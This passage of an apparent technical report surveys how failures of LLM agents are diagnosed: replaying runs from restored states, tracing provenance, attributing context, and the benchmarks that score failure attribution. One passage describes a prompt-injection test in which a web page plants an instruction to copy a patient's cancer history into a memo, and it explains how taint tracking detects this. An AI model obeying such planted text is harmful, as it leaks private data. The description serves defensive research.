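A single diagnosis is less dependable than the average across failures. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average score changed by 3.5 points, but the effect for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average.

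The failures were also unusually suitable for this kind of test. A failure was included only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. All of the failures came from small models, and 41 came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis looked for similar failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three recurring ones in 210 attempts, and the agent succeeded in most replays of all three. If stronger agents fail more by accident, one correction may have less to repair.

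### Restoring the same state

A replay can be misleading if the restored state differs from the original. Shen and colleagues checked for such differences in runs by coding agents. They started a fresh copy of the computing environment, reran the recorded commands, and compared each output and the changed files with the record. Before comparing, they masked details such as times and temporary file names, which differ harmlessly between runs.

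Even so, only 80 of 111 runs by the smaller of their two agents matched all the way through, and 70 of 94 by the larger. Most mismatches came from commands that printed unpredictable values, such as random tokens or lists whose order varied. Shen and colleagues dropped the mismatched runs from the study. This protects the remaining measurements, but it limits the results to failures that can be replayed and leaves out about a quarter of the runs.

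Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed in November 2026 that a saved state can be incomplete even when it appears to restore exactly. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the agent added no randomness. They saved the environment in 24 states, restored each one, and compared what happened next with the original run. The saved and restored copies were identical byte for byte, yet the restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

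The cause was the random number generator. A program normally takes its "random" numbers from a long sequence determined entirely by a starting value, the seed. By the time of the snapshot, the original run had used part of the sequence. The restored run had the same seed but started again at the beginning, so its tools failed at different moments. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched at both failure rates. Re-executing all the earlier actions also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

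Comparing restored copies with each other, a common check, would have missed the problem. For all 24 states, the five copies agreed with one another because they all started at the same wrong position. At least one comparison therefore has to be with the original run or a separate reconstruction of it. Identical seeds can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because five continuations that all meet the same sequence of tool failures are not five independent samples of how the tools behave.

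The final result of the task never changed in this experiment because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so checking only the outcomes would have revealed nothing wrong. No one has measured how much such differences would affect a language model, which might react to a failed tool by changing its plan.

Software can also keep using its old state after a restore. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the versions in its memory and gave no error message.

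The state also includes the number of steps remaining. Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps that the original run had left, and 31% of the larger agent's continuations ran out of steps. When they gave the smaller agent its full allowance again in ten runs, the step with the largest loss moved later in every one, which would have suggested a different place to intervene.

### A certificate for the replay

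Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who explains a failure by replay should publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run in which nothing has changed. The required rate is fixed in advance. They reviewed several replay methods and found that none reported such a certificate. *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, proposes to report how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions, but gives no figure.

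How strict the certificate should be depends on the claim. The claim "This run would have succeeded if the agent had read the policy and the tools had failed at exactly the same moments" requires a replay that matches the original event by event. For the claim "Reading the policy makes success more likely from this point", restored runs and original ones only need to succeed about equally often. Checking this takes many runs, because one original run has only one outcome.

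A placebo replay doesn't replace the certificate. If the changed run and the placebo both start from the same faulty restoration, comparing them is fair, but the result may describe a situation the original agent was never in. Checks of past events can also miss errors in hidden state, such as a position in a random sequence, that affect what comes next. Luan and colleagues found that every event they restored matched the record, and Shen and colleagues verified every command, but neither result guarantees that the hidden state was right.

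The demand seems reasonable for published explanations of why agents fail. For everyday debugging, it would be enough for a developer to replay the unchanged run a few times and see whether it still fails in the same way before testing any changes.

### What an agent sees and what it has done

Suppose a refund agent sends a customer 80 euros instead of 60. A developer could restore the run just after the payment and edit the agent's history to show that it sent 60. The agent would then continue as if nothing had gone wrong, but the customer would still have 80 euros.

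Editing the history alone tests how seeing a mistake affects the agent's later behaviour, not what would have happened without the mistake. It can also create a situation that could never occur in a real run, such as this one, where the agent's history contradicts the shop's bank account. To test the whole effect of the payment, the developer has to restore the run to a point before the payment or correct both the history and the account.

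In their experiments on inherited code, Jin and colleagues instead changed the code and kept the conversation the same. Their results therefore measure the harm from what the agent had done, while the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues measure the harm from a model seeing its earlier errors.

If a replay uses recorded results for earlier tool calls, the tools don't run. The agent receives a message that it created a file or changed an order, but the file doesn't exist and the order is unchanged unless the developer restores them separately. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where the relevant outside state is reset, isolated or restored.

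Some actions can't be undone. A developer can't take back an email that a customer has read, and rerunning the recorded commands could send a second one. Most replay studies avoid this by working in simulations. Canale and Soulis simulated the entire shop, and *Causal Agent Replay* uses imitation tools and doesn't cover real side effects. With an imitation payment service, a developer can safely repeat a refund many times, but the results apply to the real service only as far as the imitation behaves like it.

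### Models that do not repeat themselves

Many developers use a language model hosted on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to one such model, with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls returned the same response as before. The sample is small, but *Causal Agent Replay* also notes that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, because the way a server groups requests changes the rounding errors in the calculation.

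The developer can reuse the recorded replies for the steps before the change. There are no recorded replies for the steps after it, so the developer has to run several continuations and compare success rates. The developer also has to replay the run while the original model is still available. If the company updates the model before the replay, a different model continues the run.

### Who continues the run

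Liao and Liang tested how much this matters. They collected 60 failed runs in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had attempted household tasks in a text-based game. At three steps in each run, they prepared about six alternative actions. They tested these actions with different models, chose the action that looked best, and measured how much it helped the original agent in new continuations.

Testing repairs with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, led to worse choices than testing them with the original agent. With five continuations per alternative, the repairs chosen using the larger model raised the agent's chance of success by 25 points less. Twenty continuations by the larger model were about as useful as one by the agent.

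One reason is that the larger model often succeeded without any repair, so its results did not show where the smaller one needed help. But this doesn't explain everything. In 37 of the runs, different repairs had worked better for the two models. When Liao and Liang tested these runs again with new continuations, each model still did better on average with the repair that had worked better for it before, and in eight runs this difference was clear for both models.

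Even a later version of the same agent was a poor substitute. After the researchers trained the agent on successful repairs, the new version chose repairs that were worth 55 to 60 points less to the old version. Setting the temperature to zero to make the test repeatable also lowered results by 8 to 13 points across the two agents they tested in this game. It makes sense to test a repair with the same model version and settings that will use it. This need not take much compute, since running three continuations per alternative with the agent itself, instead of five, lost only 2 points.

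Changing the model can also change which step seems to be at fault. In a second set of runs from the same game, Liao and Liang recorded which of the three steps offered the most helpful repair. The larger model's result matched the original agent's in 32% of the runs. Two halves of the original agent's own continuations matched each other in 62%, so much of the disagreement was due to the change of model and not to chance. The losses were smaller in other environments, and in a customer service test no repair helped much, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

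### Choosing the replacement

A replay tests only one possible replacement for a step. If the replacement is poor, the step can look harmless even though a better action there would have made the run succeed. In the late-delivery case, Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the refund of 2.66 euros at step 42 with one of 12.26 euros, and all five continuations failed. A different action at step 42 might still have worked.

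A replacement can also be too good. In the ten-step refund run, a developer could replace the misspelled note at step 1 with a correct payment of 60 euros. The run would probably succeed, and the spelling mistake would wrongly appear to have caused the failure. To avoid this, the replacement should do the same job as the original action and use only information that the agent had at the time.

### The number of replays

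Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per failed run to trace how the agent's chance of success changed from step to step. About 55 of these tested steps that other models had labelled as mistakes. In simulations based on their measurements, the full procedure without those tests identified the step with the largest drop exactly in 28% of cases and to within three steps in 47%. When several steps each cause a small drop, random variation between samples can easily change how they rank.

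Testing one suspected step takes much less computation. Canale and Soulis used only ten continuations per diagnosis, so their estimates for single cases were rough. A developer can also shorten the run before investigating it. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly removes steps from a failed run and keeps only those needed to reproduce the same error. In the paper's replay study, this cut the median run from 129 steps to 8. Some of the remaining steps may be correct, since an agent may have to open a file before it can make a mistake in it.

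The same system replays a recorded failure to check that it recurs, and removes or replaces single steps to test whether the failure depends on them. It accepts a proposed fix only if the agent passes the task twice. This rules out some lucky passes, but an agent that passes half the time without the fix still has a 25% chance of passing twice even if the fix does nothing.

### An effective repair point may not be the origin

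Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could save the run, and so could correcting the amount at step 40. Both replays would show a large effect, but only the first changes the step where the error began. The later repair may even have the larger effect, because the agent has fewer steps left in which to make another mistake.

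This hardly matters to someone who has to rescue a run, but it matters to someone who wants to prevent the next failure, because correcting the amount at step 40 doesn't change the agent's tendency to skip the policy.

A replay that corrects the step where the failure began can also end in the same failure. In the earlier example of pre-emption, a replay with a correct message from the reader would still end in a refund of 80 euros because of the calculator's hidden defect.

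## Tracing where information came from

Replay can test a suspected step, but a run may have dozens of steps, and each test takes several continuations. It takes less work to start by tracing the wrong answer back through the messages and documents that went into it. The *provenance* of a piece of information is the record of the sources it came from and the steps that produced it. Provenance narrows down where an error could have entered, but rarely shows exactly where it did.

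### The refund as a graph

To record provenance, the harness gives every document, message and output an identifier. Each time a stage runs, the harness notes the identifiers of everything it put into the prompt and of whatever came out. A failed run of the refund chain could leave this graph:

```
order O1 --------+
policy P1 -------+--> policy reader --> message M1 --+
instructions I1 -+                                   +--> calculator --> refund R1
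                                   instructions I2 --+
```

An investigator starts at the wrong refund and follows the arrows backwards. The refund came from the calculator, which received M1 and its own instructions. M1 came from the reader, which received the order, the policy and its own instructions. If the chain had also updated a stock list, no arrow would lead from that update to the refund, so the investigator could ignore it.

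Programmers call this *slicing*. Mark Weiser described it in 1981 as a way to cut a program down to the statements that can affect a chosen value.

All four histories of the wrong refund have the same graph, because the same stages ran on the same kinds of input. To tell them apart, the investigator has to compare the contents at the two ends of each arrow. For example, if P1 lists a fee and M1 doesn't, the reader lost it. If the policy was outdated, these comparisons show no error, so the graph helps only if the record of P1 includes its date.

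### Data dependence and control dependence

The arrows from O1, P1 and M1 show *data dependence*, which means one output used a value from another. A step can also have a *control dependence* on a decision that determined whether it ran.

Suppose the harness runs the calculator only if the reader judges that the customer returned the item in time. The amount of the refund then depends on the price and the fee, but whether there is a refund at all depends on the judgement about the deadline. If the customer was actually late, someone who traced only the amount would miss the mistake.

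One action can have several origins. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. The paper's benchmark therefore pairs each action with a specific question, such as which policy governed it or where one of its values came from, for a total of 1,396 questions.

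### Standards and systems for recording provenance

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for these graphs. It has three basic types: entities (such as a document or message), activities (such as a model call) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). The relation "used" links an activity to its inputs, and "wasGeneratedBy" links an output to the activity that produced it.

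A third relation, "wasDerivedFrom", is stronger because it means that the input affected the output. W3C illustrates the difference with an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture was not derived from the paint. The standard doesn't specify how to find out whether one thing was derived from another. Similarly, finding a passage in a prompt doesn't prove that it affected the model's output.

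*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to language model agents. Its software records each model call's prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings, and links each tool run to the calls that informed it. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software captures inputs and outputs automatically.

Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print. A user can trace a surprising choice at layer 2 back to the exact prompt and sensor data, or forward to every later choice that may need checking. They demonstrated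 these queries on an imitation of the printing process, but did not measure how often the queries lead to the true source of an error.

Many companies already monitor ordinary software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording each operation as a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a call to a generative model. These conventions had no official release as of August 21, 2026, according to Boyu Wang (2026) on the website of the software company TrueFoundry.

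Spans show which operation started another, but not which outputs each operation used. For example, the harness may start two model calls one after the other even though neither uses the other's output. To get the refund graph from spans, a developer also has to log which earlier outputs went into each prompt.

### Recorded, declared and inferred links

A provenance graph can mix links of very different reliability. A survey of 71 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separates them by how they came about:

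| Link | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The harness logs it during the run | The calculator's prompt contained M1 |
| Declared | The model reports it | The reader cites section 4 of the policy |
| Inferred | A person or model judges it afterwards | The 80 in the refund came from the price in M1 |

Recorded links are reliable but show little beyond inputs and outputs. Declared links, which the model reports itself, are the weakest evidence. A model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Its written reasoning is also generated text, so it isn't direct evidence of how the model reached its answer.

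Any claim that one stage was responsible for a failure relies on inferred links, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The survey also distinguishes influence from support, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

The record itself may also be open to doubt. The survey found few reports of protection against later changes to a record. Such protection matters when the company under investigation is the one keeping the record.

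### Which passages in a prompt made a difference

One way to find out whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for all the sentences in a prompt at once. They remove random sets of sentences and, each time, compute the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

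log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 for a sentence that stays in the prompt and 0 for one that is removed, and b is a constant. The weight w of each sentence is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the method needs few trials. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 trials were enough.

Suppose the shop's policy has the heading "Free returns" above a paragraph about postage. The reader reports "no fee" with a probability of 90% when the heading is present and 30% when it is removed. The heading gets a weight of about 3, which is the difference between the two values on the left side of the formula. A search for text that supports "no fee" would find nothing, since the heading is about postage. The removal method finds the heading because it measures what caused the statement, which makes it useful for tracing misreadings.

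Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. They remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, and they check whether the scores correctly rank the effects of removing random sets of sentences. Both tests rely on removal, so they share its limitations. If the policy states the fee twice, for example, removing either sentence alone may change nothing.

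The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies that host models often don't provide. Liu and colleagues instead had three small open models read the record, and measured how sensitive the models' preference for the agent's actual action was to each part of the history. Each small model needs three passes over the record, compared with 64 for ContextCite in their tests. The combined system, which calls another language model when the three disagree, named the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the record directly. The answer key lists sources that are visible in the record, so these figures don't show whether the agent's own model relied on those sources.

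### Knowledge without a source and text without a match

A model can also answer from its training, which leaves no link in the record. Removing a passage has little effect on the answer if the model learned the same information in training, so a low score can mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that it was redundant.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether the scores could separate these cases. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three from outside it. They tried to use the scores of four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to sort the passages into those the model had learned and those it hadn't. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods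 were not built for this task, so Trinh and colleagues had to devise rules for turning scores into labels. However, on the two smaller models, no other cut-off did noticeably better.

A more direct check is to change the key fact and ask again. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two nearly identical contexts, only one of which contains enough information to answer it. A correct answer when that information is missing suggests that the model is relying on its training. In the refund chain, a developer could delete the percentage from the policy. If the reader still reports 25%, the number came from somewhere else.

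Rewording can also hide the link between a text and its source. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction to include a patient's cancer treatment history in a report. The agent summarises the page, then writes a memo that repeats the instruction in other words. A search for matching text misses the connection. Software that follows the path from page to memo raises an alarm, but it can't distinguish this memo from harmless research that took the same route. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, finds the link by comparing meanings. That link is still an inference, because two texts can also have similar meanings when both drew on a third.

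### Separating local from upstream causes

Records of existing systems seldom contain a full provenance graph, so some attribution methods have a language model reconstruct one from the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, call their method CHIEF. It works as follows:

1. A model divides the run into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and adds links between them.
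2. For each subtask, the model writes a description of what success would have required. CHIEF starts from the last subtask and looks for agents and steps that fell short.
3. For each suspicious step, CHIEF checks whether an earlier step accounts for the error. If none does, it treats the error as local.
4. If one does, CHIEF searches upstream. When agents kept repeating an action, it blames the planner if the planner kept giving the same instruction, and the executor if the planner tried new approaches that the executor failed to carry out. Otherwise, it follows the data back to the step that first turned a valid input into a wrong output.
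5. It dismisses errors that the agents later corrected.

The check in step 3 resembles the correct-input test, except that a model judges from the text whether the input was valid, without rerunning the stage.

CHIEF's results on Who&When show how much the graph contributes by itself. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each version named the same agent or step as the human labels. All versions received the correct answer to the task.

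| Version | Hand-built teams: agent | Hand-built teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| Graph without the later checks | 37.9 | 19.0 | 66.7 | 24.6 |
| Full CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

The graph alone made it easier to find the right step but harder to name the right agent in the longer runs of the hand-built teams. Most of the improvement came from using the graph to check what each step had done with its input. The method depends on the graph being right, and Wang and colleagues warn that links the model invents can lead to a wrong diagnosis. They designed CHIEF to find a single cause, so it may not suit failures that build up from many small errors.

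### Checking how each stage used its source

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) centres its method on this check. In its example, one step correctly calculates that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A dependency graph connects all of these steps, but finding the error requires noticing where a correct source led to an incorrect statement.

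BLADE uses Jev, a model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. For every step in a run, it asks which earlier step the current one mainly relies on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It keeps links with a probability of at least 30%. It then takes up to two likely sources for each step and asks how the step used them. There are nine possible answers:

| Result | Answers |
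|---|---|
| No problem found | Faithful use; source not actually used; not enough evidence |
| Possible new error | Treated an unverified claim as fact; used information that does not fit the task; misread the source; corrected one error but added another |
| Existing error | Passed it on; corrected it |

Finally, Jev reads the whole record together with these findings and picks the decisive step. Every step remains a candidate, because a misuse of a source may have done no harm, and the decisive step may have no finding against it.

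Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and Who&When Pro, a later collection in which researchers inserted errors into runs. Averaged over five groups of runs, BLADE identified the labelled step in 57.6% of cases, compared with 52.0% when Jev received only the record. They also measured what each kind of evidence added on four of the groups. The table gives the percentage of steps BLADE identified correctly.

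| Evidence | Hand-built teams | Assembled teams | Magentic-One, inserted errors | DyLAN, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 24.1 | 50.0 | 78.7 | 52.6 |
| Record and dependencies | 27.6 | 51.6 | 78.4 | 53.9 |
| Record, dependencies and checks of their use | 31.0 | 54.0 | 80.9 | 56.6 |

Using dependencies alone raised accuracy in three groups and slightly lowered it in the fourth. Checking how steps used their sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points in every group. These gains are small. In 1,147 runs, the checks corrected 34 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong, a net improvement of 29. The 3.4-point gain for the hand-built teams comes from just two runs.

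The dependencies also helped BLADE decide which handoffs to check. It examined 13% to 23% as many as a version that checked every possible pair of steps, and it did as well or better in three groups.

A decision where a new error is found is much more likely to be the decisive step in runs with inserted errors than in natural failures. In the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, 59.5% of such decisions were the labelled decisive step. In Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for decisions where no new error was found. Natural runs often contain several mistakes, so a developer who finds a misread source in one has a reason to look closer, but probably hasn't found the origin of the failure.

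### Blame in programming languages

BLADE takes its idea of judging a handoff from a programming technique. In 2002, Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen described *contracts* that assign blame when two pieces of software fail to work together. A contract states what the caller of a function must supply and what the function must return. If the caller of a refund function supplies a negative price, the contract assigns blame to the caller. It assigns blame to the function if the price is valid but the refund is more than the customer paid.

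Functions that receive other functions as inputs pose a particular problem. The software can't check an input function in advance, because that would mean trying it on every possible value. Instead, it checks the values that go in and come out whenever something calls that function, and records whether the calling code or the code that supplied the function is responsible for each value.

BLADE's unwritten contracts require a receiving step to preserve its source's meaning, respect the task's requirements, and not treat a guess as a fact. Ordinary code can check a software contract, such as one that forbids negative prices, but BLADE needs a model to judge whether an agent misread a message. Its findings are therefore only evidence for the final diagnosis, whereas a broken software contract immediately establishes which part is at fault.

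The unwritten contracts could also mislead in the clashing instructions case, because BLADE compares a step with the requirements of the user's task, not with each stage's specification. It would probably report that the calculator misread a gross price as a net one, even though the calculator was following its instructions.

### Errors that leave no link

Tracing backwards through the graph finds only information that the run used. Suppose the shop lists its restocking fees in a second document, which the reader stage could have opened but didn't. The path from the wrong refund leads back only to the order and the first policy document, which are both correct. The graph doesn't show what the reader stage should have consulted, so an investigator needs the stage specification to find the omission.

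Agents that get stuck pose a similar problem, because the failure is something they didn't do. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for repeated attempts separately from tracing the flow of information. It looks for the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition, which might be an unclear instruction or a failure to follow a clear one.

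Links can also be missing because nobody recorded them. Hiding one in ten links spoiled nearly half of the searches for minimal repair sets described earlier. Even a complete graph wouldn't reveal a faulty stage in the case of the clashing instructions, because both stages used their sources as instructed. If the harness recorded the instructions as inputs, however, the path back from the refund leads to I1 and I2, so an investigator can read them side by side.

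## Judging the cause by reading the record

To explain a failed run, a person or a language model usually reads the record and names the agent and step that caused the failure, without using a graph or a replay. A model can do this in a single call, without a saved state, even for a run that nobody could repeat. The result is a judgement about a text, and researchers have mostly tested these judgements by comparing them with human ones.

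### Three ways to ask a model

Research on this method largely starts from Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues labelled in 2025. They tried three procedures:

- *All at once:* The model receives the task and the whole record, and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step:* The model receives one step at a time, answers after each whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
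- *Binary search:* The model picks the half of the record that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

For a 50-step run, binary search takes about six calls, while going step by step can take 50.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The agent is easier to name because a team has far fewer agents than a run has steps, and a high score on agents may not require much understanding. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, wrote a simple rule that looks for error messages, repetition and drift away from the task. On the runs by hand-built teams, the rule named the right agent 65.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o. Both named the right step 17.2% of the time.

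Step accuracy also depends on the length of the run. In Who&When, runs by the automatically assembled teams average 8.7 steps, and a random guess is right 12.0% of the time. Runs by the hand-built teams average 51.6 steps, and a random guess is right 4.2% of the time.

### Results in late 2026

Comparing methods is difficult because papers use different models, and some papers give the model the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on the same runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the labelled step.

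| Method | Assembled teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

ReCast has a language model read the record, and takes the numbers the model computes internally at each step instead of asking it for a written judgment. A small network, trained on about 2,500 other runs, uses these numbers to score the steps.

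CHIEF scored about 12 points higher for the assembled teams in its original paper, which shows how much the setup affects the score. The best methods of late 2026 find the labelled step in roughly half of the short runs and a third of the long ones.

Choosing what the model reads can save a lot of money. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) start from the final result and follow handoffs and repeated values backwards. They then give the model those steps in detail and a brief overview of the rest. They reran ten other methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. With two models, CoLFA was 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than the best of the ten and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

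### Failures with a known cause

Human labels can be wrong, so *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) creates failures on purpose. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject an error there and let the run continue. They use that step as the label. This method gave them 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks, including video as well as text.

This is much stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, but it isn't quite proof. Although the original run succeeded from the same point, agents vary between runs, and a continuation without the injected error might sometimes fail too. Placebo replays would measure how often that happens.

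Models do much better on these runs. In the tests by Jin, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna found the injected step in 63.6% of runs when it read step by step, but only 33.3% when it read everything at once. The step-by-step procedure probably does better because it stops at the first error it finds, which is usually the injected one, since everything before the injection comes from a successful run.

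Trained methods do better still. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same collection. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% without a language model. It counts words and word fragments in each step, and learns from labelled runs which of two steps is more likely to be the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

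These scores don't carry over to natural failures. On TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures labelled by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the word-counting method found only 27.1% of the labelled steps. Some of the difference comes from the number of steps and the amount of training data, not from how the errors arose. Runs from Who&When Pro have about 6 steps to choose from and those from TraceElephant about 27, and the program had 6,257 failures to learn from in the first case and 218 in the second. But ReCast, which learned from a separate set of runs, also found only 35.7% and 27.0% of the labelled steps in two parts of TraceElephant.

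Injected failures are also not independent tests if they come from the same original run. *CatchBench* (2026) excludes Who&When Pro partly because its published data doesn't identify which failures came from the same run.

### What the record leaves out

A reader can judge a step only by what the record contains. Many collections keep what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the refund chain, a reader of such a record could not tell the dropped fee from the clashing instructions, because the two cases differ only in the calculator's prompt.

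TraceElephant therefore includes each agent's full input. Naagarajan and Streif cite it as evidence that access to the full record can change how well a method attributes failures. The low scores above show that the task is still hard with a fuller record. They don't measure how much the fuller record helps, partly because the word-counting program read at most 800 characters of each step.

Sometimes the missing information is outside the record. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B to decide whether customer service runs had failed, and it called 99% of them failures. Success depended on the final state of a database, which the model couldn't see, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, models could run code and tests while investigating a failed software task, and this access helped some models more than others.

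### High scores without reading

Naagarajan and Streif then examined what a good score means, using failed runs they had collected of agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. On three of their five sets of runs, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any method they tested. On the other two sets, it was right 15% and 41% of the time.

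The rule works because of how the runs were labelled. Most of the agents failed by giving up, for example by passing the customer to a human without changing the order. No particular action had ruined the task, so by convention the label went to the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Some runs had only one step, so the last step was the only possible answer.

They replayed 596 failures from a second, larger set of runs to find out how often an action ruined the task. After each step, they applied the correct database changes and checked whether the database could still reach the right final state. Some step made this impossible in only 66 failures (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop. In other collections, it ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for a telecom service agent.

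This test finds only points of no return, a stricter criterion than this report's definition of a decisive step. If an agent gives up at step 5, the task is still possible, but persuading the agent to continue might have made the run succeed. The other 530 failures may therefore still have causes, but the database cannot confirm any step in them as the right label.

On 38 failures that did have a confirmed step, position rules lost their advantage. The best one was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

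The convention also makes models look worse than they are. GPT-4o tended to name an early mistake, which might be a sensible answer. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral-Small-24B that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

### Correcting for position

Their proposed correction is to subtract what a method could score without reading anything:

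advantage = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

The rules are to always name the first step, the middle step or the last step. To avoid picking a rule that was just lucky, one chooses the best rule on half of the runs and measures its accuracy on the other half. A method gets credit only if its advantage over that rule is statistically clear.

A version of this correction was applied to published accuracies for Who&When. The table shows each system's accuracy, with its advantage in brackets and an asterisk if the 95% interval for that advantage excludes zero. The best position rule scores 15.9% for the assembled teams and 12.1% for the hand-built ones.

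| System | Assembled teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% (+35.7*) | 27.6% (+15.5*) |
| CHIEF | not included | 29.3% (+17.2*) |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% (+27.0*) | 20.7% (+8.6) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% (+22.2*) | 17.2% (+5.1) |
| Best result in the original study | 25.4% (+9.5) | 8.6% (−3.4) |

RAFFLES uses several evaluators, and CORRECT uses patterns from past errors. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures whose causes were established by replay or injection. The model keeps a clear advantage on the assembled teams even without the correct answer to the task, at 37.3%.

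A slightly better rule, always naming the second step, is right in 26.0% of the assembled teams' runs, which is more than the best original result. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still do well against this rule. Subtracting the position score therefore removes much of the apparent skill of some methods but not of others. Two small models that look for the first mistake in a mathematical solution also hold up well, beating the best position rule by 9 to 33 points.

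A method may make good use of the text and still perform worse than a position rule if the labels follow a convention the method doesn't account for. A negative result therefore doesn't mean that the method doesn't use the text.

### Clues that an injected error leaves behind

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for shortcuts other than position in three benchmarks. They asked whether a high score requires comparing a step with the rest of the run. That comparison is necessary, for example, to notice that an agent claims to have found a book it never found.

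The clearest case comes from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game and supplies 311 of the runs in Who&When Pro. The agent normally writes out its reasoning, but after the injected error the run continues without any. Choosing the last step with written reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%). GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% by reading the records.

To test whether models use the shortcut in the data, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the steps after the error. This moved the end of the reasoning to the last step but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The two models that Xu and Gao had trained on ALFAgent's labels had scored 99.7% to 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points, and one of them could then find almost none of the errors.

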